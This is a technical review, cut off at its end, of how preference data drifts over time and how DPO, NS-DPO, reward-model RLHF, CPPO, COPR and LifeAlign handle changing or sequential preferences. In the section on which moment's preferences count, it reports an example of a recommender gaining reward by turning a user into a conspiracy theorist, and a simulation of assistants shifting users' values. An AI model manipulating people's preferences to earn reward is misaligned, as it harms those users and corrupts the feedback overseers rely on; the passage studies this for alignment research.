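### Changes over days and over years

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured short-term change by asking people the same questions repeatedly. Participants completed up to five sessions within two weeks. In each session, they made 60 comparisons between pairs of hypothetical kidney patients, choosing who should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and drinks per day before diagnosis. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, in shuffled form so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

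On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They did so most often when each patient had several advantages over the other. Someone who flipped a coin every time would do so 34% to 38% of the time, depending on the number of sessions.

Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict each person's choices, including one that adapts DPO to this kind of data. That model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent people than for the most consistent. The difference alone does not show that preferences changed, because random answers are hard to predict even on the same day. There is better evidence of change from models trained on one session and tested on later ones, because their errors for the least consistent group increased with the number of questions since training. This trend was clear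 for three of the four training sessions tested and borderline for the other.

Surveys show larger changes over longer periods. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) collected 10,360 cases in which a survey put the same question to people in the same country in two different years between 1985 and 2022. They measured how far the answers moved along the response scale, as a fraction of its length. In Bangladesh, for example, the share of people who called army rule very good or fairly good rose from 6.8% in 1996 to 39.0% in 2018, a shift of 0.25 on this measure. About a fifth of the cases shifted by at least 0.10, and a quarter by 0.03 or less.

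Six language models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3, predicted the spread of survey answers in each of two years. For each model, the analysis kept the questions on which that model showed the most background knowledge. Where opinion had shifted by more than 0.03, a model's predictions for both years were closer to the same survey than to the other in 80% to 87% of cases. The predictions also typically changed less between the two years than the surveys did. When the prompt gave no year, the prediction matched the newest survey best in fewer than half of cases. Naming the year improved about as many predictions as it worsened, but naming the older year helped on average where opinion had changed most.

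Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, found a similar lag in newer models. They placed 40 countries on a map of cultural values, first using survey data and then using the models' predictions. Without a year in the prompt, Gemini 3.6 Flash's predictions best matched surveys from an average of 4.5 years before the latest one. For Claude Opus 4.8, the average was 7.0 years, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus fell in between. The latest surveys were already about three years old or more. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt made almost no difference.

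Both studies test what models predict about a population, which may differ from the answers those models tend to write. Neither shows how much of the lag comes from pre-training and how much from preference data. Still, a model whose information about public opinion is outdated is unlikely to correct for old preference labels on its own.

### Telling change from noise

Suppose someone chooses answer A over answer B in March and B over A in June. They may have changed their mind, but the Bradley–Terry model also allows for such reversals when the rewards are fixed. If the person has a constant 70% chance of choosing A, two independent choices will disagree 42% of the time. Most preference datasets contain even less information, because they have only one label for each pair.

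Repeated labels make it possible to separate the two. Let p₁ be the probability of choosing A at the earlier date and p₂ the probability at the later one. If the labels are independent, then

disagreement between dates − average disagreement within each date = (p₁ − p₂)².

In the earlier example about interview clothes, 80% of people preferred A in 2005 and 30% did in 2025. Two labels from 2005 disagree 32% of the time, two from 2025 disagree 42% of the time, and one from each year disagree 62% of the time. The 62% is 25 percentage points above the average of the two same-year rates, which is the square of the 0.5 change in the share preferring A. Noise alone would not produce this gap. Developers could detect drift by having people relabel a sample of old pairs, with some pairs repeated in the same session to measure the noise.

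This test shows whether preferences changed but not whether a model should follow the change. Many participants in the kidney study relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

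They also report that the least consistent people changed the importance they gave to each fact over time, with a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the measure of change. This correlation is weak evidence of new moral views, because the measure adds up the changes from one session to the next and so can only rise. Estimates based on 60 answers would also differ between sessions by chance.

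When someone's ratings change, they may sometimes have had no preference to begin with. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people in the PRISM dataset who had rated identical exchanges more than once. One person scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Among 44 cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, the researchers attributed 25 to people having no real opinion and 14 to opinions formed on the spot. They found only one case of a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts cover only the inconsistent ratings, and they depend on the researchers' judgement of what there was in each exchange to have an opinion about.

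The strength of a preference helps predict whether it will last. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. Their choices were very inconsistent on pairs where they had originally rated one answer only slightly better, so the researchers tested reward models only on pairs where one answer was rated much better.

The distinction matters because developers should give old labels less weight if they are out of date, but keep them all if they are merely noisy, since averaging over more labels reduces the noise.

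### Which moment's preferences should count

Even a complete record of someone's changing preferences would not settle what a model should do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget this and order fast food. The assistant can follow either her earlier instructions or her current ones.

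Changing preferences are harder to handle when the assistant can influence them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, which differ in whose evaluation of the assistant's actions counts.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being influenced |
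| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the assistant | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence on their preferences allowed | May leave the assistant little to do |
| Myopic reward | The person at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Limits what the assistant can do and can still reward influence such as clickbait |
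| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Someone has to choose the version |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of the person, each comparing the result with having no assistant | May permit only inaction |

In one of their examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob dislikes the first item, so the system loses 100 points. But that item also changes his mind, so every later item earns 100 points. Under real-time reward, the system gains from influencing Bob if it plans for three or more steps. Under initial reward, it doesn't influence him if he starts out sceptical, but it keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts out as one. Regularly retraining the reward model may not help if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, because he would keep asking for conspiracy content.

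Ordinary reward-model RLHF partly fits more than one row. Carroll and colleagues liken it to final reward because people judge an answer after reading it, and to myopic reward because training usually optimises only for the next answer. If developers used a fixed reward model to train an assistant over long conversations, the objective would be closer to initial reward.

The latest label is not always the best informed. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that people usually judge an answer before they have acted on it. Someone may like a piece of financial advice when they get it and regret following it a year later. A dataset that records only the first judgement would miss this change.

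The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes weighing a person's past, present and expected future values together. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) cite this idea in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* and simulate a population in which assistants both learn and influence their users' values. At each step, the assistant's estimate of its user's values moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values. The user's values move a fraction α towards that estimate and a fraction w towards the values that suit current conditions.

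Suppose those conditions change at a steady speed v. Leaving out random variation and the influence of other people, these rules imply that users end up behind by

(v / w) · (1 + α/λ).

With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, users lag three times as far behind as they would without an assistant. An assistant that learns slowly could therefore slow the change in the views of the people it learns from, and their new labels would understate how much those views would have changed without it. This influence is built into the simulation, so the result does not show how strong it is in practice.

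### A reward that depends on the date

If developers decide to serve current preferences, they need a way to estimate them from labels of different ages. The dynamic Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a separate reward at each time t:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ( r(x, A, t) − r(x, B, t) ).

Statisticians developed this model largely for sport, where a team's strength changes between matches. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) traces it to 1994 and describes its role in the Glicko rating system, which many chess sites use. Giving recent results more weight is one way to estimate current strength. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) estimates changing scores with few assumptions about how they change, and its guarantees hold even if the Bradley–Terry model is not exactly right.

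Preference data are harder to work with than sports results because a dataset rarely contains the same two answers twice, whereas the same teams meet many times. A language model has to generalise from a change in people's preference between two answers to their current preferences between similar pairs.

Son and colleagues apply the dynamic model to DPO in a method called non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO). Each pair carries the time step t at which someone labelled it, and the aim is to fit preferences at the current step, T. The method multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that shrinks with age:

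NS-DPO loss = −γ^(T−t−1) · log σ( β log( π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x) ) − β log( π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x) ) ), summed over the pairs.

The discount γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. A pair from the most recent step, T − 1, has a weight of 1, and each earlier step multiplies the weight by γ. A γ close to 1 gives nearly ordinary DPO. The rest of the derivation is the same as for DPO, because the reward at time T scores both answers in a pair and the incomputable constant still cancels.

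### How much change the theory allows

Son and colleagues do not assume any particular pattern of change. They assume only a limit on its total size, which they call the variation budget. If θ_t is the list of numbers that defines the best policy at time t, the budget B_T satisfies

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ + ‖θ₃ − θ₂‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖ ≤ B_T,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Preferences can use up the budget in one jump or in many small steps. In the paper's artificial task, for instance, they turn gradually from one direction to another at right angles to it. This takes a total of about 3.1, whereas a direct jump between the same two points would take 2.8.

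The result concerns regret, the expected reward of the best policy at time T minus that of the trained policy, both measured by preferences at time T. With n pairs and d features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is at most of order

d · √B_T · n^(−1/4).

For a fixed budget, using 16 times as many pairs halves this limit. Without drift, the usual rate is n^(−1/2), so the same increase would cut the limit to a quarter.

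The limit arises because a low γ leaves too few pairs to learn from, while a high γ lets outdated pairs pull the estimate towards old preferences. The proof balances these effects by setting γ = 1 − √(B_T / (dT)), which is about 0.94 for the artificial task. It also requires a simple class of policies, good coverage of the possible answers and some labels from every time step. To set γ this way, developers would need to know the variation budget, B_T, which they rarely could.

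The guarantee is also weaker when preferences change steadily. The proof assumes that the number of labels per time step stays within a fixed range, so collecting more pairs means covering a longer period. If preferences change at a constant rate, total change, and therefore the budget, grows in proportion to n. The limit then rises as n^(1/4), so more data no longer guarantees a better policy. The limit falls only if total change grows more slowly than √n.

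### Discounting after a reversal

To see what discounting does to a dataset, suppose 100 time steps contribute equal numbers of pairs, and the share of people who prefer A on the interview question drops abruptly from 80% to 30% at step 81. Only 20% of the pairs reflect the new opinion.

With γ = 0.95, a pair from step 100 has a weight of 1, one from step 81 has 0.38, and one from step 1 has 0.006. The weights of all 100 steps add up to 19.9, and the last 20 steps account for 12.8 of that, or about 65%.

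Weighting the steps unequally reduces the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted steps that would give an estimate with the same precision. It equals the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 19.9² / 10.3, or about 38 steps.

A simpler alternative, the sliding window, discards all pairs older than a set age and weights the rest equally. The table compares several choices on the same data.

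| Method | Weight on new opinion | Effective sample, in steps | Estimated share preferring A (true value 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 20% | 100 | 70% |
| γ = 0.95 | 65% | 38 | 48% |
| γ = 0.90 | 88% | 19 | 36% |
| Last 33 steps | 61% | 33 | 50% |
| Last 20 steps | 100% | 20 | 30% |

Discounting at γ = 0.95 only just reverses the majority. A window of 20 steps is best here because it matches the date of the change, which developers would not normally know. Discounting also helps little immediately after a change. If the reversal had come at step 96, the new labels would have had only 23% of the weight at γ = 0.95, and the model would still have learned the old majority view.

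The same discount factor γ applies to every question, although some preferences change faster than others. Advice on office clothes may go out of date while people's preference for correct arithmetic stays the same. Discounting old labels to reduce the influence of outdated clothing advice then also gives less weight to arithmetic labels that are still useful.

### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO on the artificial task, with 20 pairs in each of 100 time steps. It ranked more than 80% of test pairs correctly for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97. A sliding window of the right length eventually did about as well, but it took more training steps and was more sensitive to the choice of length.

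The researchers then trained Llama-2-7B, a chat model from 2023, on three kinds of changing preferences. None of the changes came from people revising their opinions.

- **A sudden change of judge.** One reward model labelled UltraFeedback answers up to a set time step, and a different one labelled them afterwards. The researchers varied the date of the switch and the share of pairs on which the two disagreed.
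- **A change from helpfulness to safety.** The labels on requests from HH-RLHF first favoured the more helpful answer and later the safer one. The change was sudden in some runs and gradual in others.
- **A change of country.** Survey answers from the United States gave way over the middle third of the period to answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil.

After a late, sudden change that affected most pairs, NS-DPO ranked test pairs with accuracy up to about 20 percentage points higher than ordinary DPO or IPO. As in the example above, the ordinary methods had learned mostly from old labels. NS-DPO and DPO did about equally well when the two reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer. They also did equally well when there was no drift, so discounting did no visible harm in that case.

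NS-DPO led by more than 10 points when preferences changed gradually from helpfulness to safety. The printed formula for this change runs backwards in the middle third, which is probably a misprint. In the tests on national opinions, NS-DPO ranked over 60% of pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for the ordinary methods.

Son and colleagues also tried adding the time step to each prompt and training with ordinary DPO, which could have let the model learn which preferences belonged to which period. This made no meaningful difference in the tests on national opinions, possibly because they used step 101, which never appeared in training. The model therefore had to infer that step 101 belonged with the most recent labels.

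The results for the change from helpfulness to safety benefited from information that developers would not have, because the researchers calculated γ from the known time of the change. A change at step 81 gives a γ of about 0.76, which puts over 99% of the weight on new labels. The other two tests used a γ of 0.95 throughout, so they are a fairer guide to how the method would perform in practice.

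All the tests measured how well the implicit reward ranked pairs. Earlier results showed that a model can rank answers well and still write poor ones, so it is unclear how much NS-DPO would improve the answers a model writes. The simulated changes were also simpler than real ones, ending with a stable period in which every new label reflected the same preferences. NS-DPO is still a standard reference on the subject. *Controllable AI* (November 2026) cites discounting as the remedy for an outdated reward.

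### What each route has to redo

Discounting is not specific to DPO. Son and colleagues derive NS-DPO from a weighted loss for an ordinary reward:

−γ^(T−t−1) · log σ( r(x, chosen, T) − r(x, rejected, T) ), summed over the pairs.

Developers could train an explicit reward model on this loss without otherwise changing its design. Under the ideal conditions described at the start, the reward model would lead to the same policy as NS-DPO, so the choice between the two depends on what each requires after preferences change.

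With DPO, developers retrain the policy on the reweighted pairs. With reward-model RLHF, they refit the scorer and then run reinforcement learning again, which takes more computation. However, they can immediately use the refitted scorer to pick the best of several answers from the old policy, so users may see some benefit before the policy changes.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a way to avoid refitting the reward model as well. The model adapts to new preferences from examples in its input, which include how long people took to make each choice. In tests on synthetic data and records of human decisions, the method did better than existing ones when preferences changed. A policy trained against the old scores would still need further training.

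Both routes also require a choice of which model to start training from. Suppose the original reference model was equally likely to write A and B in the interview example, and β is 0.1. A policy fitted to the 2005 labels gives A a log-probability 13.9 higher than B's, which makes A about a million times as likely. The best policy for 2025 gives A a log-probability 8.5 lower than B's. Reaching it therefore means changing the difference by 8.5 when training starts from the original reference model, or by 22.3 when it starts from the 2005 policy.

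If reinforcement learning starts from the 2005 policy, even an accurate new reward model will almost never reward B, because that policy almost never writes it. DPO can learn from B directly because the recorded pairs include it.

Both routes go wrong if developers also make the 2005 policy the new reference model. The 2025 labels then reduce A's log-probability lead over B by 8.5, from 13.9 to 5.4. Even with perfect training, the updated model would write A about 220 times as often as B, although 70% of people now prefer B. *Controllable AI* makes the related point that the KL penalty limits how far a policy can move but cannot correct an outdated reward. Going back to the original reference model avoids this problem but may lose other things the model has learned since.

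### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare DPO with reward-model RLHF on timestamped preferences that change over time. Son and colleagues compare NS-DPO only with other direct methods. Keswani and colleagues use real people's repeated choices, but their models predict those choices and do not generate answers.

*Value Drifts* (2025) provides the closest comparison. It examines how post-training changes a model's stance on subjects such as immigration and climate change. The researchers first applied supervised fine-tuning, then used PPO, DPO and SimPO to train models on preference pairs that favoured one stance. SimPO is a direct method that needs no reference model and aims for a set margin between the two answers in each pair.

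PPO mostly kept the stance the model had learned in fine-tuning. DPO strengthened the stance that the preference pairs favoured, but it moved the model only part of the way if the fine-tuned model had rarely taken that stance. SimPO caused smaller changes than DPO, apparently because it stops adjusting the model once the margin is wide enough.

If the same pattern held after a real change in public opinion, DPO would follow new labels more readily than PPO, though not completely. That would be useful when the new labels reflect a lasting change and harmful when they reflect noise or a biased group of raters. But the experiment gave each model a single set of preferences, so it did not test mixing old and new labels or reversing a preference the model had already learned from earlier pairs.

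A direct test would compare direct preference optimisation with reward-model training using the same dated labels from real people, the same discount on older labels and the same starting model. People would then judge the models' answers by their current preferences, including answers to questions on which opinion had not changed. Relabelling some of the old pairs would show how much of the disagreement between old and new labels was noise.

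## Learning new preferences without losing old ones

Developers rarely collect all their preference data at once. They may train a chat model to be helpful, add safety labels months later, and then adapt the model for a medical service. Each stage usually starts from the previous stage's model, and the earlier data may no longer be available. A company that adapts someone else's open model may never have had that data, and privacy rules can stop the original developer from keeping it.

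Training on the new pairs alone can undo what the model learned from the old ones. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Retraining on the old and new data together avoids most of it, but this takes more compute with every stage and requires all the old data.

Some losses are intended, as when a model learns the 2025 labels in the interview example and stops recommending a suit. A common measure, backward transfer, does not separate these from unwanted losses. It is the average change in score on earlier tasks, from just after the model learned each one to the end of training. Suppose the score on clothing advice, judged by the 2005 labels, falls from 0.80 to 0.30, and the score on arithmetic falls from 0.90 to 0.88. Backward transfer is then −0.26, almost all of it from a change the developers wanted. Most work on sequential training assumes that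 every earlier preference should last, whereas NS-DPO assumes that old labels may be out of date.

### What a second round of DPO does to the first

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, measured how much an ordinary second round of DPO damages the first. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one preference and then on another, in both orders, using four datasets:

- **HH-RLHF:** helpfulness and harmlessness
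- **HelpSteer2:** verbosity and coherence
- **PKU-SafeRLHF:** helpfulness and harmlessness, with many harmlessness pairs that set a refusal against a clearly unsafe answer
- **UltraFeedback:** instruction-following and honesty.

They used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights, here about 1% of the total. After each stage, they measured the average implicit-reward margin and the ranking accuracy on held-out pairs for both preferences. Both metrics use the original model as the reference, so that model has a margin of 0 and an accuracy of 50%.

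In HH-RLHF, harmlessness training cut the helpful margin from 0.731 to 0.228, a fall of 68.8%. When the order was reversed, helpfulness training cut the harmless margin by 23.6%. But in PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmless margin grew from 14.07 to 16.93 during helpfulness training.

A simple calculation accounts for most of these differences. Let π₀ be the original model, π₁ the model after the first stage and π₂ the model after the second. For any answer,

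β log( π₂ / π₀ ) = β log( π₁ / π₀ ) + β log( π₂ / π₁ ).

If the second stage changes the probabilities about as much as it would have starting from the original model, the final margin should be the sum of the margins each stage produces alone. The table compares this sum with the measured margin, both for the preference the model learned first.

| Order of training | Margin after first stage | Margin from second stage alone | Sum | Measured margin after both | Accuracy before and after second stage |
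|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, helpful | 0.925 | −0.362 | 0.563 | 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, harmless | 0.731 | −0.508 | 0.223 | 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, coherence | 4.048 | −0.363 | 3.685 | 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, verbosity | 0.925 | −0.005 | 0.920 | 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, helpful | 14.071 | 1.318 | 15.389 | 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
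| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, harmless | 0.622 | 0.761 | 1.383 | 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, honesty | 8.195 | 6.152 | 14.347 | 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, instructions | 5.331 | 7.471 | 12.802 | 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

The sum is within about 12% of the measured margin in six of the eight runs. In HH-RLHF, harmlessness training lowers the helpful margin by 0.508 when it comes first and by 0.503 when it comes second. The 68.8% fall is therefore mostly a side effect of harmlessness training that would occur even if the first stage had taught the model nothing.

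The harmless margin in PKU-SafeRLHF probably grew for a similar reason. Helpfulness training alone also raised it, perhaps because the preferred helpful answers in this dataset are mostly benign. Bhandari and colleagues instead emphasise the strength of the safety signal, and a margin of 14 could certainly fall a long way before the rankings changed. The growth made little practical difference, since the model already ranked almost all these pairs correctly.

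A model's average margin on an old preference can rise while its accuracy on that preference falls. In PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness training doubled the average margin on helpful pairs but lowered accuracy on them by about 10 points. This can happen when training on a strong second preference greatly raises the margins of some of the old pairs and greatly lowers others. Suppose every helpful pair has a margin of 0.6, and harmlessness training adds 10 to half of them and subtracts 9 from the rest. The average rises to 1.1, but the model now ranks half the pairs wrongly.

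Developers could estimate the damage in advance by training a copy of the original model on the new preference alone and testing it on the old one. In the five runs where the copy scored 51.4% or less on the old preference, the second stage reduced the two-stage model's accuracy on that preference by 6 to 11 points. In the other three, the copy scored above 70% and the second stage did no harm. This evidence comes from only eight runs with one random seed. The models were tested only on ranking recorded answers, so the results don't show how their own answers changed.

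### Gradients at right angles

One possible cause of forgetting is that every step towards the new preference is a step away from the old one. To test this, Bhandari and colleagues calculated the gradients for the new and old preferences at several points during the second stage. They compared the gradients' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

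The average similarity ranged from −0.007 to 0.028 across the eight runs. The second stage's total change to the LoRA weights was also almost at right angles to the weights from the first stage, and only 4.5% to 16.1% as large.

These results rule out a sustained, direct conflict in the trained weights, but the test may be too coarse to detect a weaker one. In UltraFeedback, the similarities were 0.004 and −0.001, even though training on either preference alone raised accuracy on the other from 50% to about 85%. Because the measure was close to zero even when each preference strongly helped the other, a value close to zero elsewhere is poor evidence that neither preference harms the other.

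Steps at right angles can also cause damage by themselves. Suppose the loss on the old preference grows with the model's distance from some ideal point, and the model starts 1 unit away. It then takes 300 steps of 0.1 units, roughly the number in an HH-RLHF stage. Each step is at right angles to the direction of the ideal point, so the cosine similarity is always zero. By Pythagoras' theorem, each step adds 0.01 to the squared distance, which rises from 1 to 4, so the model ends 2 units away.

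### Which reference model to use

Each DPO stage needs a reference model, which can be the original model or the latest one. Bhandari and colleagues trained each stage against the latest. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards that the two stages' labels imply, and training is perfect, the two choices lead to different policies:

- **Latest model as reference:** π₂ is proportional to π₁ · exp( r₂/β ), and therefore to π₀ · exp( (r₁ + r₂)/β ).
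- **Original model as reference:** π₂ is proportional to π₀ · exp( r₂/β ).

Using the latest model as the reference keeps the first reward in the target. If developers use the original model instead, they need to include some of the old pairs in the new training data to keep the earlier preference, because the target no longer includes the first reward.

The disadvantage of using the latest model as the reference is that the KL penalty restarts from zero at every stage, so small movements can add up. Suppose β is 0.1 and the labels at every stage slightly favour longer answers, giving them a reward advantage of 0.1. One stage multiplies the odds of a long answer by 2.7. After ten stages, the odds are about 22,000 times the original, although no stage moved far from its own reference. If the original model were the reference throughout, the odds would be only 2.7 times the original.

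The same accumulation preserves outdated preferences, as in the interview example. Bhandari and colleagues did not train any models with the original reference in the second stage, so their results can't show how much the choice of reference matters in practice.

### Repeated rounds on related tasks

Lin, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *Repeated post-training is not Self-improving*, use the term "scientific amnesia" for a different kind of loss, in which a training process fails to carry over lessons about which values work for settings such as the learning rate or β. A model could keep all its old abilities while its developers repeated the same mistakes in every round.

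In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on programming problems in three successive rounds of DPO, each using the latest model as both starting point and reference. The experiment compared five ways of choosing the training settings, ranging from random selection to a language model with a record of past results. With four of the five, the highest score fell between the first and third rounds. It rose only with a fixed schedule that gradually lowered β and raised the learning rate.

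This is weak evidence that repeated DPO makes models worse. The main experiment used one random seed, and its scores were all multiples of one sixteenth, so three of the four falls were the smallest possible. The scores also came from batches during training, and the rounds used problems of different difficulty. The experiment had no control model trained only on the third round's problems. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to three seeds, the average change ranged from −0.125 to +0.167, and they could not statistically distinguish any of the procedures. They also did not retest the models on earlier rounds, so the study does not measure whether the models forgot earlier preferences.

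### Two places to forget

In reward-model RLHF, an old preference can disappear from the reward model, the policy or both. *CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) measured the loss in a reward model trained first on people's choices between summaries of posts from a Reddit forum about relationships, then on choices between summaries of posts from other forums. The model's accuracy on the relationship summaries fell from 74.4% to 69.7%, a loss of about a fifth of its advantage over chance.

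A method called memory aware synapses (MAS) halved this loss, leaving accuracy at 72.0%. MAS estimates how strongly each parameter affects the network's output, then penalises changes to the most influential ones during later training. Accuracy on the new forums was almost the same with MAS (74.8%) as without it (75.0%).

The policy can forget old preferences even if the reward model does not, because reinforcement learning on new prompts does not train it on the old ones. This is easier to fix than forgetting in the reward model, because an intact reward model can grade new answers to old prompts. Developers therefore need to keep only the prompts, whereas replaying old preferences with DPO requires labelled pairs. But if the reward model has also forgotten, further training on old prompts pushes the policy towards the reward model's mistakes.

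Developers can keep a reward model from forgetting old preferences by retraining it on all the data at every stage. Zhang and colleagues call this approach iterated RLHF and trace it to work from 2022 that periodically retrained both the reward model and the policy on old and new data. D2PO also updates its discriminator regularly, but only to keep up with a changing policy while the preference stays fixed.

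A reward model may need retraining even if nobody's preferences change. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues this for training in repeated rounds, where the policy's new answers supply the next set of comparisons. Suppose most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities, so the best-fitting scores depend on which comparisons are most common, and this changes with the policy. The paper therefore proposes a model that compares two answers directly. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, what this model learns does not depend on which policy wrote the answers.

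### CPPO: deciding which answers to learn from

Continual proximal policy optimisation (CPPO) extends the reward-model route. It adds a penalty to PPO for moving away from the previous stage's policy, and varies both the penalty and the strength of learning from one answer to the next:

1. The policy writes answers to the new prompts, and the reward model scores them.
2. CPPO classes an answer's probability as high or low if it is more than 0.85 standard deviations from the average, and does the same for its reward.
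3. It gives each answer a learning weight, which multiplies the usual PPO objective, and a retention weight, which multiplies the squared difference between the answer's log-probabilities under the new and previous policies.

| Answer | Learning weight | Retention weight |
|---|---|---|
| Probable, high reward | Raised | Raised |
| Probable, low reward | Raised | Lowered |
| Improbable, high reward | Raised | Lowered |
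| Improbable, low reward | Lowered | Lowered |
| Neither high nor low on at least one measure | 1 | 1 |

CPPO weights training examples so that the policy keeps good answers it already writes often, but is freer to drop poor answers it often writes and to adopt good ones it rarely writes. The policy also learns less from answers that are improbable and poor, which Zhang and colleagues regard as noise. CPPO can set the weights by a fixed formula or learn them for each batch.

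Zhang and colleagues tested CPPO with GPT-2 models on the two groups of Reddit forums, assuming that the first group's data was unavailable during the second stage. They scored the results with a larger model trained on preferences from both groups. After both stages, CPPO with learned weights scored 3.21, compared with 2.61 for PPO with the same protected reward model and 2.67 for iterated RLHF. On relationship posts, PPO's score fell by 0.08 during the second stage, while CPPO's rose by 0.16.

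Much of CPPO's lead over PPO is unrelated to retention. After the first stage, when there was no earlier task to forget, CPPO already scored 3.18 on relationship posts, against 2.63 for PPO. It also did better than PPO on three tasks that were not learned in sequence, which suggests that it is partly a more stable form of PPO. The retention penalty still matters, because without it the score on relationship posts fell by 0.14 during the second stage.

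The test is also mild, because both stages reward good summaries and differ mainly in subject. The second stage therefore introduces new prompts more than new preferences. The study did not compare CPPO with DPO.

### COPR: storing a target for each old preference

Continual optimal policy regularisation (COPR) extends the direct route. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *COPR*, who include several of CPPO's developers, start from the formula for the best policy that also underlies DPO. They avoid its incomputable constant by considering only the recorded answers to a prompt. The target share for an answer y is

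target(y) = π_prev(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / ( the sum of the same quantity over the recorded answers ),

where π_prev is the policy from the previous stage.

COPR assigns rewards rather than learning them. The chosen answer gets +a and the rejected answer gets −a, where a is a random number between 0 and 1 that averages one third. If a and β are both 0.3 and the previous policy was equally likely to write either answer, the target shares are 88% for the chosen answer and 12% for the rejected one. Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the policy's shares and the target shares, and adds ordinary fine-tuning on the best answer.

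To retain old preferences, COPR stores 5% of the earlier data together with the targets. During a new stage, the policy's error on these stored targets should not exceed its value at the start of the stage. If it does, COPR automatically increases the weight of the old targets, then reduces it again once the error falls.

A fixed target is useful when training replays the same old pairs repeatedly. The preprint *COPR* (2024) points out that DPO widens the margin further each time it replays a pair, so it can overfit the few pairs that developers have kept. COPR stops widening the margin once it reaches the target. The target's size is somewhat arbitrary, though, because it doesn't depend on how strongly people preferred the answer. The first version of COPR, by Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2023), kept a scoring module similar to a reward model, which also let it learn from unlabelled prompts.

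Zhang and colleagues compared COPR with DPO and CPPO on two sequences. In the first, Llama-7B learned to answer questions, summarise Reddit posts and continue film reviews in a positive tone. In the second, the task was always to answer Reddit users' questions, but the subjects changed between stages. The table shows average scores from preference models, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the last stage.

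| Method | Different tasks: score | Different tasks: backward transfer | Different subjects: score | Different subjects: backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF retrained on all data | 0.786 | – | 0.879 | −0.0004 |
| CPPO | 0.742 | −0.031 | 0.890 | −0.013 |
| DPO with 5% of old data | 0.758 | −0.024 | 0.858 | −0.021 |
| COPR | 0.778 | −0.019 | 0.877 | −0.001 |

COPR did better than CPPO across different tasks. CPPO scored slightly higher across subjects, but its lead of 0.013 is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.042. Zhang and colleagues attribute CPPO's weaker result across tasks to its reward model, which has to learn each task in turn and is a bottleneck when the tasks have little in common. This is plausible, but they did not test it by giving CPPO a reward model trained on all three tasks.

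The comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of route, because COPR and DPO could replay old data and CPPO was designed to work without any. In COPR's own results, removing the constraint from the stored targets lowered its score on the first sequence from 0.778 to 0.712. Replacing the constraint with ordinary replay of the same data gave 0.752, so more than half of the benefit came from having old data.

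### LifeAlign: filtering each update

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, also extend the direct route, in two ways. The first is a change to the DPO loss. If m is the implicit-reward margin between the chosen and rejected answers, the new loss is

−( 1 − σ(m) )² · log σ(m).

The added factor reduces the influence of pairs that the model already ranks confidently, and does so more sharply than ordinary DPO. When the margin grows from 0 to 2, a pair's influence falls by a factor of about 4 in DPO and about 61 in LifeAlign. LifeAlign mixes stored pairs from earlier tasks into each new dataset. With this weighting, the old pairs have little effect while the model still ranks them well, and more if it starts to rank them less well.

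The second part, called memory consolidation, edits the LoRA update after each task:

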